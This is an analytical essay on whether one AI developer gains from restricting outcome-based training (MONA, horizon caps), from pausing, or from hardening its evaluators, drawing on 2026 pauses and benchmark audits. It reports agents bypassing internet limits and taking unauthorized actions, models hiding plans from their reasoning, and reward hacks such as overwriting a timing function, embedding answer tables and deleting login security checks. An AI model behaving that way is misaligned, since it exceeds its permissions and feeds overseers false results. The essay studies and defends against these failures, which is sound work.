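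"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" does not recommend its method for the systems of January 2025, because the harm they could do was limited. It advises developers to try better monitoring and detection of reward hacking first. It makes an exception for developers that cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them all. By this reasoning, most developers that adopted MONA at the time would have accepted the method's drawbacks for protection they did not yet need.

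### How the cost might grow

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay on an online forum, argues that restraint could put a developer at little disadvantage today and still be ruinous later. It suggests that restraint may have been no disadvantage, or even an advantage, when the essay was written, because AI systems were not very good at working things out for themselves. For an AI capable of transforming the economy, it predicts a disadvantage that is very large and "potentially infinite". An infinite disadvantage would mean that a system trained this way could not do anything important.

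To show how strange such a system would be, he describes a worker who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end as soon as it is sent and that the boss will then judge the email on its merits. When the world doesn't end, the worker believes the same thing about the next email. Unlike a lazy or dishonest employee, who at least cares about next week's meeting, this worker has no interest in whether the project succeeds, so the boss has to provide all the direction.

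An overseer who judges an AI's proposed steps knows less about the project than the AI does. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The question may be vital or pointless, and the overseer can tell only by understanding the design almost as well as the AI does. The overseer has to choose this proposal over many others that look just as reasonable but don't advance the project. In the extreme case, judging a step means redoing much of the work that led up to it.

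Steps an AI takes to learn something are harder still for an overseer to judge. If the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer cannot see whether it really is unsure. Training therefore favours enquiries that look useful to an overseer over those that would clear up the AI's confusion.

These objections are serious for long projects in which understanding builds up slowly. They are weaker where an expert can judge a proposal from its contents alone, and evaluating a plan is usually easier than coming up with one. The essay's proposal also lets the AI think privately for hours before each step, provided it is cut off from the outside world, so the overseer does not have to follow the reasoning behind a good idea. Its author also assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and warns that his conclusions may not apply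 to language models. Language models get much of their knowledge from pre-training, which a cap on horizon in post-training would not affect.

Paul Christiano, whose 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" was a forerunner of MONA, thinks that reinforcement learning on an overseer's judgements is about as safe as training a model to imitate people, and more likely to produce a competitive system. He guessed roughly that it might cut the chance of being hopelessly uncompetitive by 30% compared with imitation. He still saw a good chance that it would fall short and that developers would need new techniques or a careful use of outcomes. He sees the main purpose of technical work as reducing "how demanding the policy ask is", or how much people must give up for safety.

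Christiano's opponent in that exchange thought that governments could ask for a lot. Rich countries already forgo a great deal of growth, without a treaty, by restricting immigration and house-building. Another participant answered that AI offers far more growth than that, and that a small country which went ahead alone could become the world's leading economic power within ten years. If this participant is right, an agreement might not survive even a modest tax. Countries might tolerate a large tax if governments are as indifferent to growth as Christiano's opponent believes, though it would still be a problem for a company acting alone.

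### Whether long horizons pay

All this assumes that training over long horizons benefits a developer. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubted that the benefit is large. They expected AI to surpass people at work that others can judge soon after it is done, such as software or bridge design. But nobody can confidently assess a strategy for running a company or a country until it has played out. Beyond a certain point, many real systems also become so unpredictable that a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore thought that a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with a firm run entirely by AI.

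Part of their evidence was that chief executives do not come from the top 0.1% in measured intelligence, though one might expect them to if processing information were the key to the job. This is weak support because, if boards also select for charisma or experience, the average intelligence of chief executives will fall short of the maximum even if more intelligence always helps.

Christiano objected that developers would be drawn to judging AI systems by outcomes even on short tasks. A developer that wants good code can read the code and ask the AI to explain it, or it can run the code and see how users react in the first hour. Running the code is an extremely useful test, especially when the engineer who wrote it is more skilled than the reviewer. Weeks later, developers would discover that some systems had tampered with the measurements, perhaps by faking user reports. They would be tempted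 to feed those late discoveries back into training, which lengthens the training horizon and may teach the system to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. A developer that respects a cap on the horizon gives up this quick repair as well as some capability.

Edelman replied that businesses would act once misbehaviour hurt their profits. He compared a misaligned AI to a disloyal employee or shoddy accounting, which companies take expensive steps to avoid. Restraint would then partly pay for itself, but only where the company eventually notices the misbehaviour and is harmed by it.

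Another reader of the essay pointed out that almost everyone might choose long-horizon systems even if their advantage were equivalent to only 50% more computing power. The reader added that short horizons could still become the norm if enough people agreed that long ones were more dangerous. The reply was that performance might improve more and more slowly as horizons lengthened, while training costs climbed because long tasks provide less data and a weaker learning signal. The most economical horizon might then stay short for a long time, far shorter than a plan to take over the world would need.

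The 50% figure was only an illustration, but a developer whose computing power doubles every six months would make up that difference in about three and a half months. With the values that Gan chose for a race among three developers, one of them would accept that delay alone only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by about 0.29, which would reduce a 50% chance of catastrophe to about 33%. If a rule bound all three, a reduction from 50% to 49.6% would be enough. An advantage that sounds minor could therefore deter a developer from acting alone but hardly matter to an agreement.

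If the reply is right that long horizons are unprofitable, a cap would cost a developer almost nothing, but it would also change little, because developers would keep to short horizons anyway. The reader made a similar point about companies that build short-horizon systems at each moment. A company that cares only about profit would do the same, and if the profitable horizon grows every year, the supposedly cautious company's horizon will grow too. A cap starts to reduce risk only when it forbids something a developer wants to do, and that is also when it starts to cost the developer something.

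The experiments described here don't come close to showing how steeply the cost rises from there. The mathematics problems had answers that a program could check. MONA's language-model tasks were two steps long, and its longer task was a game on a grid. The reader of Barak and Edelman's essay suggested a more useful experiment, in which researchers choose a task with a long horizon and try to do it using only systems trained over a shorter one. For the shop, this would mean training two copies of a frontier model for a simulated year's trading, one with credit from the whole year and the other with credit from a single step plus an overseer's approval. The researchers would have to give both copies the same computing power, count the overseer's time as part of the cost, and judge the two shops by an audit that neither copy had trained against, because the December accounts would overstate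 the results of a copy that had learned to falsify them.

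## What one developer's restraint achieves

The second premise of the argument is that restraint by one developer does little for overall safety. This has not been tested directly, because no frontier developer has announced a cap on its training horizon. The closest evidence comes from a preference for process-based training that faded, one company's withdrawal of its promise to pause, and the pauses two companies made in 2026.

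### A line that may never have existed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to endorsing a training restriction in 2023. *Core views on AI safety* suggested that limiting training to "process-oriented learning" might be the simplest way to address many problems. An AI would have to justify each step to people, so experts would continue to understand what it did. Training would not reward it for succeeding by methods people couldn't understand, and overseers could penalize it for deceiving people or gathering resources along the way. But this was one of six research directions in the document, and Anthropic presented it as an idea to investigate, not as a rule it would follow.

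Outcome-based training then became the standard way to improve reasoning models, because it was inexpensive and, as DeepSeek found, effective. Some researchers also preferred it for safety. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and a developer can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose the shop agent's chain of thought mentions a plan to falsify the accounts. If the developer penalises such thoughts in training, it will see fewer of them, but the model may have learned to leave the plan out of the text instead of giving it up. The developer would then have lost its warning. Rewarding only the final result does not directly train the model to leave such plans out.

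In 2025, safety researchers disagreed about whether the field had abandoned a line against outcome-based training. One recalled a consensus that developers should favour process-based training, and thought there had been a line, though never a hard one. Rohin Shah replied that there had been no line except in a trivial sense. He remembered perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, who favoured process-based training for safety reasons. He thought many people at OpenAI had explicitly preferred outcome-based training for safety reasons, to avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought. He said Anthropic might be an exception because of its 2023 document, but doubted that the idea was central to its thinking. Another participant agreed with Shah that some safety researchers had tried to hold a line and most had not.

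These are recollections, but Anthropic's document gives Shah some support, since it contains no commitment. If he is right, no developer held back, so process-based training is not an example of one developer holding back while its rivals carried on. That makes it weak evidence for the second premise. But people worried about the same danger wanted opposite rules, which is another obstacle to restricting training.

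Part of that conflict comes from using "process" for two different things. The researchers at OpenAI objected to scoring a model's reasoning, whereas MONA scores the model's actions, such as a request to take over the bookkeeping. A developer could use MONA without scoring the chain of thought. Shah, who worked on MONA, said he would never have opposed outcome rewards for short tasks with checkable answers. He cared about long tasks where success is hard to define. He saw signs that developers would use outcome rewards for those tasks too, but did not think the question was settled.

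### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company's safeguards should keep up with its models. The policy included a commitment to halt development if the models outpaced the company's safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

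The company's main reason was a stronger version of the second premise, that pausing alone can be harmful as well as ineffective. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the world might become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this view, a company that fell behind would also lose its ability to do safety research. The argument depends on the pausing company being more careful than whoever takes its place, which every developer is inclined to believe about itself.

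GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This matters for the choice between restraint and evaluators, because a developer that ties restraint to test results has a reason to want weak tests. A fixed cap on horizon would not create this incentive, since it would apply regardless of test results.

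Anthropic's third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements at all, according to a summary of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that nobody can yet reliably protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by a state. Doing so would take help from national security agencies.

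The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that it grades publicly. It also publishes "Risk Reports" and provides for external review of them. The industry recommendations list the safeguards needed at different levels of capability, including some that Anthropic believes no company can provide alone.

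Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, expected the change to upset people who had thought the company was binding itself. In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the promise had been partly conditional from the start. Anthropic also did not rule out pausing altogether, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the cautious equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which only the leader ever pauses.

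### The pauses of 2026

Within months, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway, and so did OpenAI.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. OpenAI then paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) reported on 21 August that this run was still on hold while OpenAI studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

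In July, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, in which its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. For several weeks, it also paused the higher-risk environments in which it trained such models by reinforcement learning. Most of this training had resumed when Anthropic described the pauses on 31 August. The company told Axios for *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it used the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed-off systems in which agents run. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new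 features.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The company later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it didn't quantify that cost or give a date for resuming. It added that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

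On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company was now moving more than a hundred others.

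Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, the delay used up half of a typical lead. In Gan's model, with Gan's values for three developers, one of them would accept a six-week delay alone only if it lowered cumulative hazard by about 0.11. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at around 15–25%. If the chance started at 20%, the delay would have to cut it to about 10%, and nobody has claimed that it did. Either Anthropic minds losing ground less than the developers in the model do, or the delay set it back by much less than six weeks of progress.

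The second explanation has some support. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that new Claude models came out in September and November, while the only delays were to the general release of some newer models and to a training run that outsiders cannot see. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders never saw the original schedule. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its investor prospectus, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences.

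There is little sign that rivals slowed in response to any of these pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal a pause, after OpenAI, but Anthropic was reacting to its own incidents, and OpenAI's September pause also had its own cause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical article. Those releases are little evidence of whether Google slowed its training, because most of that training would have happened earlier and the releases came before Amodei announced the delay. There is also no evidence that anyone sped up to exploit a pause, which could have cancelled its benefit.

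### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic had set out its case for coordination in June, in an essay called *When AI Builds Itself*. According to the summary in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned that AI systems might achieve recursive self-improvement within two years, designing and training their own successors with less and less human involvement. It called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily.

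According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The offer fits the assurance game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it, since it commits the developer to nothing until everyone else accepts.

A developer that pauses loses more progress when research is moving faster. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. On that estimate, a six-week pause in late 2026 would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week pause a year earlier.

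In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei divided his proposals by who had to act. Anthropic would give outside assessors access at once, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the rate of progress would need coordination between companies, and then between countries. Some of the coordination between companies would need government support because of legal obstacles. The essay links to a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The employees who petitioned for an international framework took a similar view.

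The reader who cited Amodei's estimates used a hypothetical example to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic gets to very powerful AI first and 60% when a less careful rival does, then stopping alone would lower the chance from 80% to 60%.

Under the same numbers, a short delay does less harm than stopping. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of being first, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70%. A delay that lowers its chance of being first to 40% reduces the overall chance to 68%. The delay is still worthwhile if the extra work raises the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic is first from 80% to more than 85%. The argument against stopping is therefore much weaker against slowing down a little, and it barely applies to a training restriction that leaves the company's position unchanged.

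It is also unclear how much of Amodei's objection concerns acting alone. He calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by all the relevant parties. If Amodei would not, an agreement would not change his mind about stopping, though he might still welcome one that slowed everyone down.

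### What a lone developer can still achieve

A developer that holds back reduces the risk from its own systems, whatever its rivals do. The incidents of 2026 came from the training and testing of particular companies' models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents no more misaligned than OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet. A company that stops running such agents removes that danger from its own laboratory until it resumes. The total risk falls most if the company with the most dangerous systems holds back.

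Acting alone can also show rivals and governments that a company can afford restraint. Heath thought that investors would have reacted strongly if a listed company had done what OpenAI did in August. Anthropic's delay partly tested this, because the company had gone public eleven days before Amodei announced it. Investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise does not show that investors liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close and the prospectus had already mentioned a delay.

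Amodei believes that good practices spread through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the clearest example, Anthropic committed in September to giving outside assessors access, OpenAI followed, and a voluntary White House accord then recommended similar steps. Zvi praises both commitments but thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised. A developer also gives up much less by granting access than by stopping a training run, so the spread of access doesn't show that rivals would copy a more demanding restriction on training. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best when Anthropic is in the lead, which accelerates the field.

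A company can also try out a rule before a government imposes it. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Regulators could learn from the trial how to separate capability research from safety research, which is hard when the same experiment serves both. But Anthropic currently draws that line itself, as Tech Trenches objects, so regulators will learn little unless the company shows them difficult cases.

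Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would start by pausing research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the offer to negotiate was serious. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. In the earlier inequality, the early pause is meant to raise p, the other side's estimate of how likely you are to cooperate. It can do so only if the other side can see the pause and believes that it sacrifices something.

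### Pauses and lasting rules

Even if all these replies are right, they support a pause more strongly than a permanent training restriction. After a pause, a developer can resume training on the same long tasks with the same rewards. A cap on horizon would stay in force, and would probably cost more as longer tasks became more profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a frontier developer can survive weeks of delay, but not that it could keep to a less profitable method for years while others did not.

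Some changes outlasted the pauses. Heath reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement-learning environments and, according to Mathur, now assesses significant new algorithms for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. Of these measures, that assessment comes closest to a training restriction, because it could lead Anthropic to reject a method that made its models more capable but harder to monitor. None of the measures caps the horizon or limits rewards for outcomes.

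Most of the lasting changes are improvements to monitoring and testing, which are the alternative to restraint in the argument from asymmetry. Anthropic needed both, since it stopped its riskier training for several weeks to put better monitoring in place.

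## What one developer's better evaluators achieve

Anthropic improved its monitoring in 2026 without needing anyone's agreement. The argument's third premise is that any developer can harden its evaluators alone in the same way, and that it benefits from doing so. Both claims hold up well for failures that a developer can check by running a program. They are much less certain for an evaluator that must judge a year of decisions in a shop.

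### Methods of hardening

The simplest method is to repair a faulty test. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips. The test timed each program with a clock function that the program could overwrite, so a program that made the clock always return zero got credit for infinite speed. One possible repair is to run the clock in a separate process that the program can't change.

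The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several such repairs in the training of a coding model. The developer tested each of the model's software changes in a separate environment, so that any tampering by the model could not affect the tests. It also deleted parts of the software's history that could reveal the answer. When a change passed the tests, another AI inspected it for signs of reward hacking, and changes that it classed as successful hacks received no reward. Other AI judges compared groups of attempts at the same task. If every attempt had failed, they investigated whether the task was hard or the test was broken. If some had succeeded, they looked for gaps in the test.

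A reward model is itself a trained model, so a developer has to harden it differently. The developer can make the reward model larger, train it on more human judgements, or train it adversarially, which means searching for bad answers that it scores highly, correcting those scores and training it again.

Zhong and colleagues apply the adversarial idea to tests, using three AI agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker tries to pass a test without doing the task. When it succeeds, the fixer rewrites the test to reject the trick. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the new test stays only if the solver passes it. The hacker then tries again. Without the solver, the fixer could stop all cheating by making the test impossible. A weak check on the fixer can also fail. For KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution, and the fixer blocked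 a legitimate programming tool along with the tricks.

Many benchmark tasks need such repairs. When Zhong and colleagues told three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, the models managed it on 323 (16%). The repairs worked much better on KernelBench than on Terminal Bench, a set of varied tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The researchers had a stronger AI attack the repaired tests with tricks that other teams had published. The repairs cut its success rate from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench. When it had to find its own tricks, its success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench.

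The difference is likely because the KernelBench tasks share one test program, so a repair for one task protects the others. Terminal Bench tasks have more task-specific checks. A shop is more like Terminal Bench, because a developer that has made the stock count reliable still has to deal with bookkeeping and messages to customers.

### How hard a reward model can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model trains against an imperfect evaluator. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the team, at OpenAI, used one large reward model's scores instead and treated them as the truth. They used the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They then trained a language model to score highly on one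 of the smaller reward models. Its score from the large model rose at first and later fell.

For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

R is the true reward compared with the starting model's, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the model's answers have changed since training began. The constant a reflects how much true reward the model gains as it moves away from its starting point, and b reflects how quickly the evaluator's flaws reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

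The slope of the curve is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero, and the true reward peaks, at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

At its peak, the true reward is b times the distance from the start. It falls back to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

Gao and colleagues found that a was about the same for reward models of every size, while b fell as they grew. A larger reward model therefore has a higher ratio a/b, so its peak is further out and higher. In an invented example, a is 1 for both reward models, and b is 0.4 for the smaller and 0.3 for the larger.

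| | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Divergence (d²) at the peak | 20 | 106 |
| True reward at the peak | 1.79 | 3.09 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 12.2 | 28.0 |

A developer that switched to the larger reward model but still stopped at a distance of 4.5 would get a true reward of 2.46, up from 1.79. It would have to train further to get 3.09. If it trained that far with the smaller reward model, it would get only 0.69. It could easily make this mistake, because the reward model's own score keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

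A developer can also replace the reward model during training with a new one trained on the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k equal stages, each starting with a fresh reward model, raises the true reward by b·d·log k. In the example, replacing the smaller reward model once, halfway to its peak, would raise the true reward from 1.79 to 3.04, almost as much as using the larger one. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same after each replacement, and it no longer holds when the stages become too short.

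Later work found limits to what a better reward model can do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, so a developer can't avoid overoptimization by doing without one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much human judgements help. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

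√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more training doesn't help without more data, and each additional comparison is worth less than the one before. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern well. As in the work of Gao and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for people, and the team selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model.

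A reward model that is accurate on a fixed set of examples may still be a poor one to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested AI judges on creative writing and found that models trained against the more accurate judges did not always write better. Judges that gave only a verdict usually worked better in training than judges that reasoned first. A developer that chooses its evaluator by accuracy on a fixed test may therefore miss the one that works best in training.

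Some hacking can also remain after the reward is improved. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), improving the reward and training a larger model both reduced hacking, but the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the improved reward.

### What audits of tests have found

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that tests are often wrong even in programming, which ought to be the easiest subject to evaluate because a developer can run the code. In February, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

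According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then studied each one, ran its tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers separately examined each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI summarizes the broken share as about 30%.

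The faults fell into four types. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably have guessed, and others were misleading. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this last fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review identified it in 4.1%.

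Only tests that check too little let a model pass with bad work, but the other faults are also dangerous if a developer uses such tasks for training, because they punish correct solutions and reward a model for guessing what the tester had in mind. In the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a participant who had audited the whole benchmark complained that some tests required the exact names the original programmers had used, and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. A model that trains on many such tasks practices working out how its evaluator thinks, a skill that would particularly worry safety researchers.

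Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tests that accept bad work. An AI attacker wrote software changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan counted a task as hackable if one of these changes passed but behaved differently from the reference solution. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless, but on 21.8% of the tasks the newer attacker's changes went wrong, or at least differed, in a case that the fault's description specifically mentioned.

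Rajan also examined successful attempts that the makers of an open coding model had used to train it. Of 873 attempts, 19.4% differed from the reference solution in a case that the task description mentioned. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes that had still passed the tests. One contained its own table of answers and used the test's random numbers to look them up. Another removed security checks from a login system. No person reviewed these cases, and two AI reviewers' estimates ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

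These audits support the claim that a developer can improve its evaluators on its own. Rajan's checks of the 49 tasks cost $14.36 in fees for using AI models, and the checks of the training data cost $45.88. A frontier developer has far more tests, but checking them would cost very little compared with training on bad ones.

Repairing a hackable task is harder than detecting one. Rajan had an AI write new tests to block the hacks, and 61.9% of the new tests rejected the reference solution. An AI judge that assessed the tests declared seven hackable tasks repaired, but only one was. Running each test on both the reference solution and the hack shows whether it works, and with this check Rajan's method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. A shop has no reference solution for a year's trading, so its owner would have to rely on something more like the AI judge.

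### Automating the search for fixes

Once a developer can measure a failure, AI may be able to do much of the work of fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five copies of an AI researcher built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the copies shared their findings.

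The team designed the scoring to resist gaming. They measured each failure with three to five benchmarks, and the AI researchers never saw the test questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The scorer combined these fractions so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even one benchmark. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The team held back another benchmark that the AI researchers did not know about.

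On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. When the AI researchers worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so having several different evaluators was part of the reason the methods worked.

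Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the AI, which could test and revise about 150 methods, while the people could not revise theirs. An AI researcher is still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

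In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both scores cover only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues warn that the scores don't measure overall alignment. The researchers also don't know whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training in question here.

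These results strengthen the third premise for failures that people already know how to measure. For other failures, the AI researchers have no measure of progress to work with. Some may be too new or rare to have a benchmark, and some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. An AI could produce research with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, leaving a developer confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues accept this concern, and chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks could measure the results.

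### Who gains, and how the methods spread

Many of the hacks in Rajan's audit would annoy companies that buy a coding agent, which don't want software that works only on the test's examples or a login system without security checks. Better tests also give the developer a truer picture of its progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI notes that faulty evaluations can distort both safety decisions and research priorities.

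The direct benefit for training is less clear. Rajan reports that one project strengthened the tests in three open training sets and found that models learned better from the strengthened sets. Another team, which had published its plan in advance, compared training with leaky and sound tests on short programming exercises and found a difference of just 0.20 points on new problems. Leaky tests may do little harm when the model rarely exploits them. In that case, a developer would have little commercial reason to repair them.

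Small hacks could still matter for safety. Rajan cites evidence that a model which learns reward hacking in production coding environments, which a company uses to train its real products, can go on to misbehave more broadly. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) examines this danger. If the developer can see this broader misbehaviour, it has another reason to fix its tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misalignment, so that it appears only in response to particular cues. A developer might then believe it had solved the problem and stop paying for better evaluators.

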